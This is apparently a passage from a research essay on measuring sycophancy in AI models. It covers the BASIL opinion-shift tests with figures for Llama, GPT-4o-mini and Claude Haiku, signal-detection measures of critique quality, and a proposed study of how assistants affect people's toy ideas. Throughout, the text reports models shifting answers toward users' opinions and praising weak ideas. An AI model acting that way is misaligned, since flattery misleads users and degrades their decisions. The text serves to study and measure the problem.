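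Readers rated the quality of a chatbot's information lower the more obsequious the chatbot seemed, with correlations of −0.27 and −0.33. Their ratings had little or no correlation with uncritical agreement (−0.08 and 0.00). Users might therefore distrust an assistant that flatters them but still trust one that agrees with everything they say.

The scale also doesn't measure whether the agreement was deserved, so it would penalise an assistant for correctly supporting a good idea. The raters were bystanders, and people may find flattery harder to spot when it is aimed at them. In Bo and colleagues' programming study, most students didn't notice that one of their two chatbots was more agreeable.

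*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) measures sycophancy without relying on anyone to notice it. It asks a model how probable something is and checks how the answer changes when someone expresses an opinion. The change may be reasonable, because a toy designer's opinion, for example, may be real evidence about her market. *BASIL* therefore asks each question with no opinion, with another person's opinion and with the user's. If the model shifts further towards the user's opinion than towards the other person's, the extra shift counts as sycophancy.

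The table converts the average shifts for three models into what would happen to a probability that started at 50%.

| Model | Another person expects the outcome | The user expects it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 48% | 63% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58% | 60% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52% | 54% |

If a test compared only prompts that give the user's opinion with prompts that give no opinion, GPT-4o-mini's whole ten-point rise would look like sycophancy, although most of it also appeared when the opinion was someone else's. Counting only the rest as sycophancy may still understate the problem because, as Atwell and colleagues point out, mentioning another person's opinion can hint at what the user thinks.

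BASIL also checks whether a model's answers are consistent under Bayes' rule. Suppose a model gives a toy a 40% chance of selling well. It also estimates that children would ask for a second turn in 60% of trials if the toy was going to sell and in 30% if it wasn't. After a trial in which they do ask, the chance should be

(0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 57%.

If the correct estimate is 57%, and the model answers 60% when nobody has given an opinion but 72% when the designer says she expects success, her opinion has raised its error from 3 points to 15. In Atwell and colleagues' tests, users' opinions generally increased the error when a model had adjusted its estimate too much in response to the evidence, and reduced it when the model had adjusted too little, because the two mistakes partly cancelled out.

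A model could satisfy Bayes' rule perfectly and still be wrong, for example if it started by giving every toy a 95% chance of success. BASIL also wouldn't detect that an ordinary reply had left out the toys that failed, because it examines stated probabilities.

### Part one: the same idea from different people

The following two-part test combines methods from existing studies and is not an established instrument. Part one tests the assistant's judgement, and part two tests how it affects people's ideas.

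Part one needs ideas whose quality researchers already know, half weak and half strong. It is safest to use weak ideas with faults that anyone can check. For example, researchers could take a toy that children enjoyed in trials and describe a second version with one change that makes it dangerous, much as Rashkin and colleagues damaged good short stories. The ideas should be unpublished, because a model's training data may include accounts of well-known successes and failures.

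The researchers present each idea to the assistant in separate conversations, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, with the same description and question. BASIL's results are a good reason to add a version that doesn't say whose idea it is, in case the assistant defers to strangers too. The researchers then record whether each reply advises against the idea and whether it names the actual fault. They could also score the praise in these replies with a measure such as SyPr.

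One of the four tests in *Syco-bench*, an existing benchmark, measures how much a model favours an idea attributed to the user over one attributed to someone else. This test detects bias but doesn't show how well the model judges ideas. The four tests are also only weakly related, so a model that passes one may still be sycophantic in other ways.

### Why catching weak ideas is not enough

Suppose one assistant objects to 80% of weak ideas and 60% of strong ones, while another objects to 70% of weak ideas and only 10% of strong ones. The second is the better critic, but we would rank the first higher if we counted only objections to weak ideas. *GeoContext* (2026), which tests whether models confirm false claims about locations, handles this problem with signal detection theory.

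The theory separates how well someone can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. Imagine that an assistant scores every idea for apparent weakness and objects when the score passes a threshold. Weak ideas score higher on average, but the two sets of scores overlap. D-prime, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which uses these measures to study when models should act, gives the formulas:

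d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

H is the share of weak ideas the assistant objects to, and F is the share of strong ideas it objects to. The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. For the assistant that objects to 80% of weak ideas and 60% of strong ones, d′ is 0.84 − 0.25, or about 0.6. For the one that objects to 70% and 10%, it is 0.52 − (−1.28), or about 1.8. The table shows what that difference means for 50 weak and 50 strong ideas.

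| | Objects to 80% and 60% | Objects to 70% and 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Objections to weak ideas | 40 | 35 |
| Objections to strong ideas | 30 | 5 |
| Share of objections that are right | 57% | 88% |
| d′ | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| c (positive means reluctant to object) | −0.5 | 0.4 |
| Chance of picking out the weak idea from a weak and a strong one | 66% | 90% |

A designer would have little reason to act on an objection from the assistant in the left-hand column. The best model scored 60% on the research proposals in *TASTE*, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.4 by the conversion in the last row.

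The two measures also help explain why an assistant might judge the user's ideas differently from a stranger's. If the better assistant objects to 70% of a stranger's weak ideas but only 40% of the user's, the figures for strong ideas show which of two problems it has.

| Whose ideas | Objects to weak | Objects to strong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's | 70% | 10% | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| The user's, if the assistant only holds back | 40% | 2% | 1.8 | 1.2 |
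| The user's, if its judgement is worse | 40% | 10% | 1.0 | 0.8 |

If an assistant can tell the user's weak ideas from her strong ones but holds back its objections, a developer could fix this by making it more willing to object. That change would also produce more objections to her good ideas if the assistant is worse at telling the two apart.

These estimates need a fairly large set of ideas. With 50 weak and 50 strong ones, a measured d′ of 1.8 has a margin of error of about 0.6, and researchers would need 200 of each to halve that margin. D-prime also doesn't measure how serious the mistakes are, so the researchers should separately report any dangerous toys that the assistant approved.

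Part one should continue after the first verdict. When the assistant objects, the simulated user either repeats that the idea is great or supplies a relevant fact, such as that the bricks are made of foam. A good assistant keeps its objection in the first case and withdraws it in the second. Sinha's *SycoBench-600* measures a similar ability with multiple-choice questions.

Training against sycophancy can damage a model's ability to accept valid corrections. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) took 1,000 questions that models had answered wrongly and had the user suggest the right answer. Models fine-tuned to resist sycophancy accepted between 27% and 47% of these corrections. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) tested several remedies and often found a trade-off between resisting unsupported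 pressure and responding to real evidence.

### Part two: people with and without the assistant

In part two, researchers randomly assign people to work with no AI, a default assistant or a challenging one. The challenging assistant should have done well in part one, because otherwise a poor result might only mean that its criticism was bad. Without the no-AI group, researchers could conclude that the challenging assistant widened people's ideas when it had only narrowed them less than the default one did.

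Everyone first spends 10 minutes listing toy ideas alone. They choose a favourite and estimate the chance that outside judges will put it in the top quarter. They work for another 20 minutes with their assigned help, if any, then choose a favourite and estimate its chance again. A week later, everyone does a new task without AI.

| Measure | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Each person's ideas before and after | Whether they found new directions or only elaborated the old ones |
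| Diversity across people | Whether different people's ideas became more alike |
| Quality of the best idea | Whether the search led to anything better |
| Change in confidence | Whether people became surer of good ideas or of any idea |
| Later task without AI | Whether an effect lasted once the help had gone |

In a study of new uses for car parts, Maier and colleagues measured how far people's ideas were from the centre of everyone's first ideas, before and after the assistant's help. The distance rose by 0.07 when the assistant asked questions, fell by 0.03 when it suggested changes, and fell by 0.09 when it rewrote the idea. But the distance would also rise if everyone switched to the same new idea, so researchers should also measure the distances among the final ideas. The comparison left out the participants who used an ordinary chatbot or no AI, so we don't know how much ideas change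 with a few more minutes' thought.

To measure diversity across people, the researchers could count the effective number of ideas in each group. To measure quality, they should compare the idea the judges rated highest on each person's list with the one the person chose. If a designer lists a balancing game rated 8 and a castle rated 5, then chooses the castle, the assistant may have helped her find ideas without helping her pick one.

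A fall in confidence can be good or bad. Naveed and Fain found that people who discussed policies with the accurate assistant were more likely to become less sure of their opinions than those who used the default one. The policy questions had no correct answers, so the study couldn't establish whether the doubt was justified. In part two, the judges' ratings would provide a check, because a useful assistant should make people less confident in ideas the judges rate poorly and more confident in ones they rate highly.

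The later task is necessary because people's work with AI is a poor guide to what they can do without it. Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) found in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* that predictions based on people's assisted work on logic puzzles overestimated how well they later did alone. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports a reading experiment with 168 people in which those who had used AI later solved fewer problems alone (76%, compared with 89% for those who hadn't) and skipped more.

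*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) is more reassuring. It found no sign of harm once people lost access to AI, but it tested them immediately, on the problem they had just worked on. Testing people a week later on a new kind of toy would better show whether they had changed how they look for ideas.

### What could distort the results

Having a model rate the thousands of ideas that part two would produce could bias the results. *The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality* (2026) found that three automatic judges, including ChatGPT-4o, rated machine-generated ideas above people's, but this reversed once the researchers accounted for how elaborate the ideas were. An AI judge could therefore favour the groups with assistants because their ideas are more detailed or resemble the kind it tends to rate highly. A judge from another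 company may not help much, since models from different companies tend to favour similar ideas.

Human judges who don't know which group an idea came from are safer, if there are enough of them. Maier and colleagues averaged the ratings of four experts, and the reliability of that average was 0.60, where 1 would be perfect. By a standard formula, a single expert's reliability would be about 0.27, and reaching 0.80 would take about 11 experts. Rewriting every idea in the same style and at a similar length before the judges see it would reduce the advantage of polished prose.

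Uneven dropout could make a challenging assistant look better than it is. Suppose 80 people in a group of 100 each have a best idea rated 6 and the other 20 each have one rated 3, for an average of 5.4. If criticism drives away those 20, the average rises to 6.0 even though nobody's ideas have improved. Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle had a similar problem. Researchers should save each idea as people write it and include everyone they assigned to a group in the analysis, whether or not they finished.

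Group diversity is harder to measure precisely than individual quality. Maier and colleagues calculated that they needed about 78 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. The average homogenizing effect in de Rooij and Biskjaer's meta-analysis was about a third of a standard deviation. Detecting an effect of that size would take about 175 people per group by the same method.

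Even 175 is probably too few, because that calculation treats people's scores as independent, and similarity scores aren't. Jo and Raghavan handled this with a jackknife, which estimates the uncertainty in a group's average by recalculating it with each person left out in turn. Small studies can miss real effects. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) compared 97 stories across three groups and calculated only a 55% chance of detecting an effect of the size it observed.

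The result can also depend on the choice of measure. Jo and Raghavan chose seven embedding models in advance and found that texts written with AI were significantly more alike in 19 of 28 comparisons. A researcher who tried several measures and reported only one could have concluded either that texts written with AI were significantly more alike or that they weren't.

The hardest problem is that people disagree about what makes an idea good. Judges might prefer a novel toy, parents a safe one and a manufacturer one that is cheap to make. Researchers should decide in advance which of these qualities matter and report each one separately, since an assistant could improve one and harm another.

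Early ratings can also fail to predict how an idea will turn out. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025) compared research ideas from models and experts after people had carried them out, and found large gaps between the models' early ratings and their results. With toys, researchers could build the best few from each group and watch whether children come back for a second turn. Prototypes cost far more than ratings, so researchers could test only a few, and a single toy that did well by chance might decide the result.
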